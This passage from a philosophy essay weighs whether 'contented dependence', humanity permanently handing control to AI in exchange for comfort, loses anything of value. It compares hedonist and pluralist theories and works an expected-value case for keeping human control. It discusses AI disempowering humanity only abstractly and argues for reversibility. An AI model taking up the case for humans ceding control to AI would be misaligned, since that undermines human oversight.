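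Such a limit would help a defender of contented dependence. If dependence reduced these goods from 500 units to 200, each person would lose less than one point, and a modest increase in pleasure would more than make up for the loss. But each person would lose almost 700 points if only 5 units were left, and even a large increase in pleasure might not be enough. So the pluralist still has to find out how much of these goods would survive.

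Pummer thinks limits of this kind are implausible. In the same example, increasing the other goods from 500 units to 20 million adds only 0.009 points, although a much smaller increase matters a great deal to someone who starts with little. The pluralist could instead say there is no limit unless a life contains more than a certain amount of pain. But then one extra drop of pain could make an enormous difference to how good the life was. Hedonists avoid both problems, which Pummer presents as a reason to take hedonism seriously. A pluralist who switched to hedonism for this reason would escape the puzzle but would have to face Ines's device again.

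### A modest case for comfort

The defender's best reply is that we don't need a theory of welfare for every possible mind to recognise that comfort is good. A nurse can know that relieving a patient's pain is good without knowing whether a yayfly can be happy. People in contented dependence have food, health, friends and time to enjoy them. We know from experience that these things make lives go better, and thinking about hedonium should not make us doubt it.

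Forethought gives this reply some support. It says that hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories have similar implications for how to help people today, because money, education and health usually give people more pleasure, more of what they want and more of the other things that may be good for them. Their implications differ much more for beings that advanced technology might create. Forethought compares the theories to curves that pass through the same set of points and then go off in completely different directions. The defender can say that contented dependence is close to the points we know, while hedonium is so far from them that nobody should trust any theory about it.

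This is a good answer to a critic who thinks one strange implication of hedonism discredits every judgment about happiness. It lets someone say that Ines's friendships are good for her without having an opinion about a galaxy of blissful butterflies.

But it does not establish the no-loss claim. "Nothing that matters has been lost" is a stronger claim than "comfort is good", because it implies that everything missing from contented dependence is worthless in itself. Someone can know that a meal is delicious without knowing that it contains every nutrient they need. To rule out any loss, the defender needs a complete account of what matters, or at least a good reason to think control is not part of it.

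Contented dependence is also less familiar than it sounds. People have long had friends and games, but humanity has never lived comfortably with no prospect of governing itself again. The theories agree about ordinary comfort partly because it usually comes with some control over one's life. When AI provides the comfort without the control, the theories disagree, as the five defenders do.

The critic's other answer is that the choice is permanent. A family can move to a pleasant town without a theory of the good life, because they can leave if they find something missing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules and take back authority. Modest confidence in a judgment may be enough for such delegation, but making an irreversible choice for everyone who will ever live requires much more.

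The defender might object that keeping control also affects everyone who will ever live and could deprive them of a great deal of pleasure. But keeping control, unlike losing it permanently, leaves people free to change their minds and choose dependence later.

A calculation shows how much this difference might matter. Suppose that humanity has 10,000 years left and that, on a common scale, a year of life under human control is worth 5 units per person. A year of contented dependence is worth 8 if hedonism is true and 2 if it is false. You are 80% confident in hedonism. Choosing dependence now has an expected value, for each place in the population, of

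10,000 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2) = 68,000

Suppose instead that people keep control for 100 years, find out whether hedonism is true, and choose dependence only if it is. The expected value is then

(100 × 5) + 9,900 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5) = 73,760

Even someone fairly confident in hedonism would do better to wait. If the century of study settled nothing and people then chose dependence, the expected value would be 67,820, only 180 units (about 0.3%) lower than if they had chosen it without waiting.

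The numbers are invented, and philosophers may need far longer than a century. The calculation also assumes that people can keep control while they wait, which may be difficult if companies and states that rely on AI outcompete those that don't. And if hedonism is true, people alive during the delay would be worse off because of it. Someone who lived 80 years under human control would miss out on 240 units of pleasure that AI care could have given them.
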